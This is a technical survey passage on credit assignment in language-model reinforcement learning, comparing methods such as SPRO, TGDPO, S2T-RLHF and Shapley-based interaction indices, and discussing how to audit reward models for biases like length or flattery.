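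For each token, SPRO sums the log ratios from the start of the response through that token. It subtracts the average of this sum at the same position across all responses to the prompt that reach that position, including the response itself, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. The log ratios of earlier tokens don't depend on the choice of the current token, so they cancel on average, leaving the current token's own log ratio. Comparing sums at the same position also avoids PRIME's length problem. If only one response reaches a position, its extra advantage there is zero.

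These two steps make training much more stable. With raw per-token log ratios and PRIME's averaging, accuracy fell from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160. With sums from the start but no comparison at equal positions, training lasted until about step 400 and then collapsed in the same way. With both, accuracy reached 39.9% at step 596. A signal that rewards the policy for its own drift would be expected to cause early collapse.

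On four mathematics and two programming tests, the best accuracies averaged 34.2% for GRPO, 36.0% for PRIME and 38.6% for SPRO. The paper's headline improvements of 12.9% over GRPO and 7.2% over PRIME are relative. All three methods started from the Eurus model that Cui and colleagues had fine-tuned. P2T's comparison also started from that model and ranked the three in the same order. The gains were smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, where GRPO raised the average from 20.4% to 21.0%, PRIME to 20.9% and SPRO to 22.4%.

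SPRO also shortened solutions, by about a third on the AIME competition problems (from 2,028 to 1,349 tokens). The policy's choices stayed more varied during training than PRIME's. The formula doesn't explain this result, because reinforcing the policy's own preferences would by itself tend to make its choices less varied. A run with the log ratios shuffled among tokens would help show whether they identify useful positions.

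### TGDPO and BMC: unequal weights inside DPO

DPO multiplies the log ratio of every token by the same β. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets β vary by token. It takes each token's credit from an existing model, in practice the log ratio of a model trained with DPO, and multiplies β by a positive function of that credit. The trained model can then move further from the reference model on some tokens than on others.

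The derivation uses two approximations. Zhu and colleagues first replace the objective with an upper bound that is a sum of separate problems, one for each token. In ordinary training, the policy's earlier choices determine the prefixes, but they treat the prefixes as coming from a fixed dataset so that they can solve each problem exactly. With unequal weights, the token terms no longer add up to β times the log ratio of the whole response. The credits weight the update, much as in OAR and DATC, and the method does not rely on efficiency.

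TGDPO beat the best competing method on three tests of instruction following, by up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues report that the method is robust to variations in the token-level rewards. This robustness is convenient in practice, but it makes the gains weaker evidence that the credits are accurate.

A developer can instead change the data to provide more information about individual tokens. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) describes a method called BMC, in which a language model corrects only the undesirable parts of the losing response, using the winning response as a guide. The corrected version becomes the new winning response. Training then puts extra weight on the tokens that differ between the two responses, depending on how confident the policy is about them.

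This might help because DPO compares the summed log ratios of two responses. When the responses begin with the same words, the log ratios of those words are identical and cancel. If the responses then differ in a single phrase, the preference has to come from that phrase or from its effect on the text after it. Two independently written responses may differ from the first word, in which case the preference could be divided among their words in many ways. Jiang reports better results than DPO on question answering and mathematics.

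### Whether the ratios find the right tokens

A log ratio can rank complete responses well and still credit the wrong tokens. Most tests measure only the ranking, and log ratios have a characteristic weakness even at that. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary reward models, training both kinds from the same six language models on the same preference data, with three random seeds each.

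The log ratios generalized worse than ordinary reward models to new responses of the same type and to paraphrased or translated ones. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to how the two kinds of model learn. An ordinary reward model learns through internal representations, which tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. A log ratio rises when particular tokens become more likely, which may not raise a paraphrase's score and may even lower it. Credit for single tokens seems especially vulnerable to this problem, though the study didn't measure it.

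They also rule out one common explanation, that a log-ratio model must learn to write good answers before it can recognize them. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It chose the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs but couldn't produce one itself. A log ratio measures only the change in probability. If the reference model writes a correct route once in a billion attempts, making that route a thousand times more likely gives it a clearly positive log ratio, but it will still appear only once in a million attempts. This may be why the best reward models in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* weren't the best policies.

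Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested token credit more directly in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They call the local credits "weakly identified" because training constrains only their sum. As an alternative, they train the average log ratio per token at every prefix of the response to predict whether the final answer will be right.

They then ran two tests. In the first, they used the total score to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions and measured the accuracy of the chosen ones. The second, ProcessBench, tests whether a method can locate errors in a solution and gives an F1 score out of 100.

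| Base model | Choosing: DPO | Choosing: outcome labels | Choosing: every prefix | Locating: DPO | Locating: outcome labels | Locating: every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

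The methods perform similarly at choosing solutions, and with the largest model they are practically tied. Training on every prefix is 3 to 14 points better at locating errors. One would expect this pattern if many splits fit the same totals. The solutions in ProcessBench are also formatted differently from the training data, which marked each step with labels such as ASSESS and VERIFY. Part of the gap may therefore come from the sensitivity to surface features that Razin and colleagues describe.

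The new training target is also flawed, because Gao and colleagues train the average log ratio but use changes in the sum as credit. If the average stays at 0.2, the predicted chance of success doesn't change, but each new token still gets a credit of 0.2. This violates the null player axiom, and the total credit for a promising response grows with its length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their credit isn't a difference in probability and describe it as a local shaping signal. They also standardize it before use and keep the outcome reward.

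They compared policies trained with the different credits on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging over eight answers per problem:

| Base model | GRPO | PRIME | SPRO | GRPO with DPO credits | GRPO with prefix-trained credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
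| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

PRIME and SPRO beat GRPO with both Qwen models, though by smaller margins than in their own papers, and both did worse than GRPO with the larger Llama model. Prefix-trained credits scored highest in every row, but with the Llama models they led GRPO by at most half a point.

Log ratios have a practical advantage over masking. A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at every position, so the same two passes also give the credit of every token the policy could have chosen. Gao and colleagues use this to update the likely alternatives along with the chosen token. For a given reward model, this added 0.1 to 1.4 points in the settings they compared. This approach depends on the credits being right for text that nobody wrote or checked, so they leave out improbable tokens.

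### Comparing a model with itself after it has seen the answer

The two models in the ratio can also be the same network with different inputs. In self-distillation, a copy of the policy sees extra information, such as the correct answer, and acts as a teacher for the copy that doesn't. A token that the informed copy finds more likely gets positive credit. If the network's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives the meaning of this ratio:

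log(p(token given prefix and information) / p(token given prefix)) = log p(information given prefix and token) − log p(information given prefix)

This is another prefix difference. If the information is that the attempt succeeds, the credit is the change in the log probability of success. This log probability is the soft value when β is 1, success scores 0 and failure scores minus infinity. In the earlier equation example, the chance of success rose from 20% to 70% after the setup and to 100% after the solution. The setup therefore gets a credit of ln 3.5, or 1.25, and the solution gets 0.36, compared with 50 and 30 percentage points under plain differences. The logarithm gives more weight to steps that raise a low probability of success.

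The credit depends on what kind of information the informed copy is given. Unlike the correct answer, which is fixed by the problem, a verdict on the response depends on what the policy writes. If the informed copy is given a verdict that this attempt failed, it should assign the fatal mistake a higher probability than it would without the verdict, so the ratio would reward the mistake unless the developer reversed its sign. The credit would also depend on later text, as Shapley credit does.

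In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive a matching condition for value functions. Extra information is safe if it is independent of the next token, given the text so far. They give their value function other attempts at the same problem, along with the rewards for those attempts, and train it to predict the success of the current attempt from each prefix. When they gave it the current attempt's own reward instead, it reached zero training error, but its token credits were useless on new problems.

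They keep the extra information from the policy because they think that teaching a policy to imitate a better-informed copy of itself can make training unstable. Their value function predicts the expected outcome directly, so it doesn't require any model to be an optimal policy. It was more accurate when it was given more of the other attempts, and policies trained with it improved faster than those trained with earlier methods.

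## S2T-RLHF: dividing by sentence first, then by token

Raters' comparisons constrain a response's total score but provide little information about its individual tokens. In *S2T-RLHF* (S2T stands for Sentence-to-Token), Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude that credit shouldn't be assigned at a much finer level than the judgments it is based on. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then allows limited adjustments to individual tokens.

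### Does finer credit amplify noise?

People tend to judge text roughly a sentence at a time, such as whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. A token such as "not" means little outside its sentence. The reward model is also a noisy estimate of what raters want. Chen and colleagues argue that dividing its score among tokens amplifies this noise, and that earlier work confuses precise credit with stable training.

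A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a response scores 8, its parts don't interact, and every reward-model score has an independent error of about 0.5. A leave-one-out credit is the difference between two scores, so its error is about 0.7. The average credit is 2 if the response is divided into four sentences, well above the error, but only 0.1 if it is divided into 80 tokens, about a seventh of the error. In practice some of the error would cancel, because the reward model's errors on two nearly identical texts are probably similar.

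But training on the undivided score is noisy too. In the earlier example of 100 tokens that each raise or lower the score by 1, the other tokens add noise of about 10 to each token's update. Even if every score had an error of 5 points, leave-one-out credit would have an error of about 7. Random errors of either kind average out over many responses, but errors that a credit rule repeats in every response don't. So the case for coarse credit is stronger when token credits are consistently wrong than when they are just noisy.

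### From deleted words to sentence shares

For each sentence, S2T-RLHF makes up to three variants of the response by deleting one word from that sentence, preferably a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The reward model scores each variant. The method also records how the deletion changes the sentence's embedding in a language model. It then fits an influence vector v for the sentence so that, for each deletion:

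fall in score ≈ v · change in embedding

Three deletions can't determine a vector of thousands of numbers, so the method uses ridge regression, which penalizes large values and therefore has a single solution.

The next step gives each sentence i a positive coefficient βᵢ and adds up the weighted influence vectors to get a shared direction, h = Σ βⱼvⱼ. A sentence's utility is uᵢ = vᵢ · h, which is large when its influence vector is long and points the same way as h. The method adjusts the coefficients repeatedly until they reach a fixed point, where

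uᵢβᵢ = 1 for every sentence

Each sentence's credit is then its share of the total utility multiplied by the sequence score.

This equation comes from Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*. They train one network on several tasks and want an update that helps all of them. A task's utility is, to a first approximation, how much the update improves it. Maximizing the product of these utilities, with a limit on the size of the update, leads to the same fixed point.

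For two sentences, the equations are easy to solve:

β₁²|v₁|² + β₁β₂(v₁ · v₂) = 1

β₂²|v₂|² + β₁β₂(v₁ · v₂) = 1

The second terms are identical, so β₁|v₁| = β₂|v₂|. Each utility is 1/β, so the shares are proportional to the lengths of the influence vectors, whatever the angle between them. The same is true of any number of sentences whose vectors are at right angles to each other. In these cases, the shares can be calculated from the lengths alone, without the bargaining step.

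With three or more sentences, the angles between the influence vectors can affect the credits. Suppose that in the three-sentence example the answer (A) and its repetition (B) have the same influence vector, and the caveat (C) has a vector of equal length at right angles to theirs. The credits are then 2.96, 2.96 and 2.09. Without the repetition, the response would still score 8, and A and C would get 4 each. Repeating the answer therefore raises its combined credit from 4 to 5.91. Deleting words may also miss redundant content, as leave-one-out does.

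The shares can't be negative. The earlier example had an answer worth 6, an irrelevant sentence worth 0 and a rude remark worth −2. If their influence vectors are at right angles, with lengths proportional to the sizes of these effects, S2T-RLHF would divide the total of 4 into 3, 0 and 1. The rude remark gets 1 because its effect is large, even though the effect is harmful.

### Nash's axioms and Shapley's

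Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from an agreement and who get a known fallback if they fail to agree. Navon and colleagues state his axioms for any number of players:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other available agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.
- **Symmetry:** renumbering the players doesn't change the solution.
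- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing agreements that the players wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the solution.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units or zero point of one player's utility doesn't change which agreement the players reach.

The only solution that satisfies all four axioms maximizes the product of the players' gains over their fallbacks. To prove this for two players, Nash first chose units in which the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities summing to more than 2, because mixing it with (1, 1) would give a larger product. The available points therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one side on the line where the utilities sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). By the third axiom, (1, 1) remains the solution when the unavailable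 points are removed.

Pareto optimality plays much the same role as Shapley's efficiency, but Nash's theory has no null player axiom. A player who contributes nothing can still refuse to agree, and so gets a share. Nash's last example shows that when the bargainers can divide their gains in money, each gets the same profit. Applying Nash's solution directly to three sentences sharing 8 points, with fallbacks of zero, would give each sentence 2.67, as in the uniform split.

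The division depends on the fallbacks. If the fallbacks for A and C are their solo scores of 6 and 0, each gets half of the remaining 2 points, for totals of 7 and 1. These are also their Shapley credits in a response containing only A and C. With B included, the solo scores add up to 12, more than the 8 points available, so no division gives all three at least their solo scores.

S2T-RLHF avoids the uniform split because its bargain chooses the direction h, and the method divides the score afterwards.

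| Property | Nash | Shapley | S2T-RLHF's sentence credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole total | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | only if the influence vectors match |
| Null player | no | yes | only if deleting words has no effect |
| Linearity | no | yes | no |
| Separate units for each player | yes | no | for h, but not for the shares |

The method departs most clearly from Nash in the last row. Suppose two influence vectors have lengths 3 and 1, so the shares are 75% and 25%. Doubling the second sentence's utility scale leaves h unchanged, as Nash's axiom requires, but changes the shares to 60% and 40%. Adding utilities assumes that they have a common unit, which Nash's theory does not assume. The method does satisfy a weaker property, which is that multiplying every reward-model score by the same number leaves the shares unchanged.

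Chen and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they chose Nash bargaining because its allocation is smooth, symmetric and scale-invariant, not for its game-theoretic meaning, and that similar mechanisms could replace it.

### How the shares enter training

Within each sentence, a small network gives every token a positive number, and the token's weight is that number divided by the sentence's total. The paper presents these weights as the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways to divide a whole, but the method uses only the mean.

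A token's weight w is its sentence's share multiplied by its own share of the sentence. Training then uses:

advantage of token t = advantage of the response × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(wₜ / average w)]

The clip function limits extreme values, and λ sets how much the weights matter. The credits only make some tokens' updates larger than others, as in OAR and DATC, and never become separate rewards that add up to the score. Because the multipliers are positive, every token in a response has an advantage of the same sign. In a below-average response, an influential sentence can therefore get the largest penalty even if it was the best one. OSPO, as noted earlier, makes the same error.

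This weakens the paper's theoretical case. Chen and colleagues blame instability partly on advantages having the same sign for every token in a response, which is still true in S2T-RLHF. They also argue that dividing the reward shortens the delay before each token's reward, but the formula above still multiplies every token's update by an advantage based on the whole score.

The token network is trained jointly with the policy. Taken literally, the paper's training objective is lower when the network puts weight on tokens that are already likely under the policy in good responses, and on unlikely tokens in bad ones, even if those tokens weren't responsible for the score. Training the network beforehand didn't improve stability, and Chen and colleagues attribute the stability to the limits on token weights, not to what the network learns.

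### Results for quality and stability

The main experiments used PPO to train Gemma-2-9B on the HH dataset, with a two-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model compared S2T-RLHF's responses with those of other methods. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that S2T-RLHF won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Compared with | GPT-4o-mini | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
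| Ordinary PPO | 53.0 to 36.5 | 51.1 to 39.5 |
| Attention-based credit | 51.5 to 38.0 | 48.7 to 43.8 |
| SCAR | 48.1 to 43.1 | 45.8 to 44.1 |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5 to 35.4 | 49.5 to 44.6 |
| Token weights only | 48.6 to 41.6 | 52.2 to 43.5 |

S2T-RLHF won every comparison, though its lead over SCAR was small. On all four other datasets, the larger reward model scored S2T-RLHF above ordinary PPO. But it scored SCAR above S2T-RLHF on AdvBench, a set of adversarial prompts, and attention-based credit above S2T-RLHF on two toxicity datasets. With two smaller policy models, S2T-RLHF beat SCAR by about 10 points.

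The last two rows don't support the case for dividing by sentence. According to GPT-4o-mini, the full method beat sentence shares alone by more than it beat ordinary PPO, so the sentence shares may not have improved the text at all. Token weights alone came much closer to the full method. The reward model, however, ranked sentence shares alone above token weights alone.

Replacing individual components gave similar results, and the token-level step made a larger difference than the sentence-level step. In these tests, the full method won 53.3% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. It won 51.4% with equal sentence shares in place of bargaining, and 48.5% with equal token weights within each sentence.

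Stability was the paper's main goal. The next table gives two measures of it, averaged over three seeds, for the first 1,000 training steps and for steps 5,000 to 6,000. The first is the average change in PPO's objective between checkpoints, and the second is the variance of reward scores within a batch. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Objective change, early | Objective change, late | Reward variance, early | Reward variance, late |
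|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.107 | 0.241 |
| Sentence shares only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.270 | 0.405 |
| Token weights only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.231 | 0.427 |
| S2T-RLHF | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.248 | 0.455 |

S2T-RLHF's objective changed least, but the differences between methods are smaller than the reported spreads. Its early figure is 0.0010 ± 0.0130, compared with 0.0113 ± 0.0337 for ordinary PPO. Reward variance was higher with every method of dividing credit than with ordinary PPO.

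The paper also reports that using sentence shares alone kept the policy closest to its reference early in training, with an average KL divergence of 0.0037. A later table lists 0.0057 for what appears to be the same variant, which would put it furthest from the reference.

The most dramatic result came from an illustrative run at about three times the normal learning rate. With both SCAR and attention-based credit, the reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while with S2T-RLHF it remained fairly stable. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to dividing credit too finely, but SCAR uses sentences for long responses. S2T-RLHF is also the only one of the three methods that limits how far credit can change an update, which could also explain its stability. Applying the same limits to SCAR's credits would help separate the two explanations.

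S2T-RLHF took 21.2 seconds per training step, compared with 11.7 for ordinary PPO and 27.0 for SCAR. Nearly all the extra time over PPO was spent scoring responses with deleted words, while the bargaining took 0.12 seconds.

### What happens when two spans become one

Any choice of sentences, phrases or tokens raises a question of consistency. If a developer joins two neighboring spans, the new span should arguably get the sum of their credits, since the text and its score are the same. The three-sentence example gives these totals for A and B:

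| Rule | As two spans | As one span |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 6.67 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 8 |
| Prefix difference | 6 | 6 |
| Uniform | 5.33 | 4 |
| S2T-RLHF | 5.91 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the influence vectors are equal, as before, and that the joined span keeps the same vector. Leave-one-out changes the most, because removing both copies of the answer leaves only a worthless caveat. Log-ratio credits always pass the test.

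Economists have studied a similar test called collusion neutrality, which a rule passes if players can't change their combined credit by agreeing to act together. *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that no rule satisfies collusion neutrality, efficiency and the null player axiom together. A rule can satisfy all three if only connected groups can form and the network connecting the players has no loops. A row of spans, each connected to its neighbors, has no loops.

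*Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* (Cho and Ju, 2016) identifies the rules that remain. In its version of collusion, two players stay separate but either one brings the other into any coalition, which isn't quite the same as merging. Each rule has one player as the root of the network. A player's credit is the score of that player together with everyone beyond it, as seen from the root, minus the scores of the separate branches beyond it. Adding linearity to the other three axioms leaves only these rules and weighted combinations of them.

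With C as the root, everything beyond B is the text before it, so the rule gives prefix differences, and the credits for A, B and C are 6, 0 and 2. With A as the root, the credits are 0, 8 and 0, and with B they are 6, 2 and 0. Updates based on the reward-to-go require credits that ignore later text, and only the credits with C as the root do so. Training and consistent merging are therefore both reasons to use prefix differences.

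The merging test matters in practice because developers tune their spans. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, start a new segment wherever the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities exceeds a cutoff, which is 1.75 in their main experiments. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible, so the next one is hard to predict. A higher cutoff merges segments. If a developer combined such a cutoff with Shapley or leave-one-out credit, changing it would change how much credit the same words received. Better training results might then come from the new credits, and would not show that the new segments were more natural. An auditor could report that the answer contributed 0 points or 8, depending on the cutoff.

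### Evidence for finer and coarser credit

Yin and colleagues also tested how finely to divide credit. They trained a separate reward model for each size of text unit, so their results depend on how the rewards were learned as well as how they were divided. The table gives win rates in percent on two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for response length) and Arena-Hard.

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
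|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 and 31.3 | 19.4 and 19.5 | 21.2 and 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 and 32.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Segment | 31.1 and 34.0 | 26.2 and 28.5 | 25.1 and 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 and 27.2 | 22.5 and 23.2 | 23.8 and 26.0 |

Short segments did best throughout. Tokens beat whole responses on both tests for two of the three models, contrary to what Chen and colleagues would predict. Sentences had no clear advantage in the one model where the researchers tried them. P2T's gains also came from assigning credit to units smaller than a reasoning step.

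Results also depend on how the rewards are adjusted and which reward model is used. Yin and colleagues adjust each segment's reward for the average and spread of rewards at that position in a response. Without this adjustment, Phi3-mini's AlpacaEval score with segment rewards fell from 31.1 to 19.6, a larger drop than the difference between any two units for that model. When they scored segments with a reward model trained on whole responses, Phi3-mini got 14.4, below its 18.9 before training. This is further evidence that such reward models can't reliably score partial text.

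*OPPO* (2026) makes the usual theoretical argument for token credit, which is that it concentrates learning on the tokens responsible for the result instead of spreading the variance of the final reward over all of them. This argument assumes that the token credits are accurate, so it doesn't contradict the one about noisy reward models.

At the other extreme, *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole response as one action. Its value model takes only the prompt as input and predicts the chance of a correct answer. If it predicts 75%, every token of a correct response gets an advantage of 0.25 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.75. Unlike GRPO, this method needs only one response per prompt.

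The average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Wang and colleagues found that PPO's value function could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions only near the end. They concluded that the credit it assigns reflects a token's position more than its contribution. SPPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 5.9 times as fast. A seven-billion-parameter policy did slightly better still, at 58.6, with a value model of 1.5 billion parameters.

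These results are weaker evidence about dividing a score than they seem. With the settings used here, PPO also gives every token the full final reward, then subtracts the value predicted from the text so far. A poor prediction adds noise but doesn't change the average update. The experiment shows that a poor token-level baseline can be worse than a simple one based on the prompt. It doesn't test accurate token credit, and its rewards are based on whether answers are correct, without the preference noise that concerns Chen and colleagues.

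Two other methods vary the level of detail within a response. *GEAR* (2026) compares the policy with a copy that has seen the correct answer. It starts a segment where the two disagree sharply and uses entropy to decide where the segment ends. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes two levels of credit at each step of an agent's task, based on how improbable the agent's response was compared with its other responses in the same attempt. Both methods depend on the policy's probabilities, which change during training, so the same text could get different credit later even if its score stayed the same.

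## Auditing a reward model through span credits and interactions

An auditor wants to know why a reward model gave a response a high score. The score may be high because the answer is correct, or because of the response's length, its formatting or a compliment to the user. A compliment is a span, so a credit rule can assign it a number. Length is harder to isolate because every span adds to it. If a reward model adds half a point per sentence regardless of content, each sentence's credit includes that half point without separating it from the credit for content.

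Under the null player axiom, a sentence that never changes the score gets zero credit. An auditor can therefore insert an irrelevant sentence, and if it consistently gets positive credit, that suggests the reward model rewards length. Formatting such as bullet points and bold text runs through the whole response, so the auditor can treat all of it as one player and compare the response with and without it.

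### Checking credits against a known answer

Koo and colleagues split a reward model's score among tokens, but they judged the credits by how well a policy trained on them performed. An auditor needs to know whether the credited text is what produced the score.

Span credits can be checked against human labels. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of finding the passages that support a classifier's decision. The classifiers are language models that read a document and a question and return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. They resemble reward models, which also read text and return a number. The test used 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the relevant evidence. The documents had about 37 units each, mostly sentences or table rows.

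The comparison included leave-one-out, LIME, a version of SHAP, and Jevidence, which learns to predict leave-one-out credits from the classifier's attention weights, using 44,747 separate questions and no human labels. On 20 of 24 models, Jevidence's top-ranked unit matched the human evidence more often than leave-one-out's did, even though it had learned only from leave-one-out credits. The two were about equal when removing a single unit could change the answer substantially. Jevidence did better when the model could answer without the document and when the document contained the same evidence twice, a case leave-one-out usually handles poorly.

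But an audit needs to find what the model used, so agreement with human labels isn't quite the right test. Cheng and colleagues were looking for evidence relevant to the question, whether or not the model had used it, and they count it as a strength that Jevidence finds the right evidence even when the model answers wrongly. For an auditor, this would be a fault. If a reward model gives a high score because of a compliment, a method that credits the correct answer instead will agree with the human labels and miss the bias. If a model doesn't use the document, near-zero credits for it are correct, even though they match no human annotation.

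A planted bias makes a better test because the auditor knows what the reward model responds to. The auditor could train a reward model on pairs where the preferred response usually opens with a particular compliment, regardless of quality. After confirming that adding the compliment raises the score of new responses, the auditor could measure how often each credit rule ranks the compliment first. Some test responses should contain the compliment twice, since a rule that detects one copy may miss both when there are two.

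### What two spans add together

In the three-sentence example, the Shapley credits of the answer (A), its repetition (B) and the caveat (C) do not show that A and B are redundant. An interaction index adds a number for each pair of sentences, and sometimes for larger groups.

The Shapley interaction index starts from a difference of differences. For spans i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, it takes

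v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

This is zero if i adds the same amount with or without j. For A and B, it is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 when C is absent and 8 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −8 when C is present. The index averages over coalitions with Shapley-style weights, which are equal here, so the interaction is −7. The caveat has an interaction of +1 with each of the other two sentences.

The −7 is also the change in A's Shapley credit, from 7 when B is always absent to 0 when B is always present. A negative interaction usually indicates that the spans are redundant, and a positive one means that each span's presence increases the other's credit.

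These numbers don't divide the score, however. The three credits already sum to 8, and adding the three pairwise interactions brings the total down to 3. Two later indices restore efficiency. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced the Shapley-Taylor index in 2020, and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar introduced Faith-Shap in 2023. With interactions limited to pairs, the three indices give:

| Index | A | B | C | A with B | A with C | B with C | Sum |
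|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Faith-Shap | 6.33 | 6.33 | 0.33 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

All three satisfy linearity and versions of symmetry and the null player axiom. They differ in how they treat interactions among more sentences than the limit allows, which here means the dividend of −2 that belongs to all three sentences together.

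The Shapley interaction index satisfies a recursive axiom, under which a pair's interaction must equal the change in one span's credit when the other goes from absent to present, as in the calculation above. The index therefore counts the −2 several times, assigning −1 to each pair and −0.67 to each sentence. Shapley-Taylor satisfies efficiency and an interaction distribution axiom, under which an interaction among many spans may affect only the largest groups the index reports. The −2 therefore goes entirely to the three pairs, and each sentence keeps the score it would get alone.

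Faith-Shap replaces the distribution axiom with a requirement that the credits and interactions fit the scores as well as possible. An auditor can predict any coalition's score by adding up the credits and interactions inside it. Faith-Shap makes these predictions as accurate as possible overall, weighting coalitions by size, and matches the scores of the empty and full responses exactly. In the example, every Faith-Shap prediction is within 0.33 of the true score, while Shapley-Taylor predicts single sentences perfectly but is off by 0.67 on each pair.

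R² is a common measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Over the eight coalitions, adding up Shapley credits gives an R² of 0.51. Banzhaf credits plus a constant give 0.67, the best possible without interactions. Faith-Shap with pairs gives 0.99. For an auditor who wants to predict the effects of deletions, requiring efficiency therefore worsens the fit, but including the pairs improves it by much more.

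### Negation and contradiction

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that credit each word only separately give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", which hides that the words are positive only together.

Single credits can miss such a pair completely, as a simplified version shows. Suppose a sentiment score is 2 when both words are present or both are masked, and −2 when only one is present. Either word lowers the score by 4 if it is added first and raises it by 4 if it is added second, so each gets a Shapley credit of zero, the same as an irrelevant word, even though their interaction is +8.

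Contradictory sentences and redundant ones can both have negative interactions. Suppose two sentences each score 4 alone. If they say the same thing, they may still score 4 together, which makes their interaction −4. If they contradict each other, they may score only 1 together, which makes it −7. An auditor can't tell these cases apart by sign, but a joint score below that of either sentence alone suggests a contradiction.

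### SPEX: searching without listing every group

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three. Methods that list every group become impractical on much shorter texts. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) relies on the observation that only a few groups usually matter, and searches for them without listing the rest.

It uses a version of the Fourier transform for functions of present and absent spans. Each group T of spans has a coefficient F(T), and the score of a coalition S is

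f(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of spans in both S and T) × F(T), summed over all groups T

So each group adds its coefficient if an even number of its members are present and subtracts it otherwise. The simplified double negation has only one nonzero coefficient, F(never, fails) = 2. Shapley credits and the interaction indices described above can all be computed from these coefficients with fixed formulas.

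SPEX first chooses a structured set of 256 masks. Transforming their scores sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and sums the coefficients in each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.

The next step identifies which group of words the coefficient belongs to. SPEX repeats the 256 masks after switching a chosen set of words from present to absent, or the reverse. This flips the sign of a coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. For the group containing "never" and "fails", switching "never" alone flips the sign, while switching both words leaves it unchanged. Over many changes, the pattern of signs identifies the group. Kang and colleagues choose the changes using an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from a noisy channel, so SPEX can still identify the group when small coefficients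 in the same bin corrupt some of the signs.

The method sorts the coefficients into bins in three different ways and applies these steps to each. When it identifies a group in one sorting, it subtracts that group's coefficient from the group's bins in the other two, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. It repeats this until it finds no more groups.

For a text of about 1,000 to 2,000 words, the standard SPEX setting uses 56 versions of each of the three sets of 256 masks, or 43,008 queries. A smaller setting with 16 masks per set takes 2,688 queries. Short responses don't need SPEX. Twelve sentences form only 4,096 coalitions, fewer than the 21,504 queries the standard setting would take, so an auditor can score every coalition and compute the interactions exactly.

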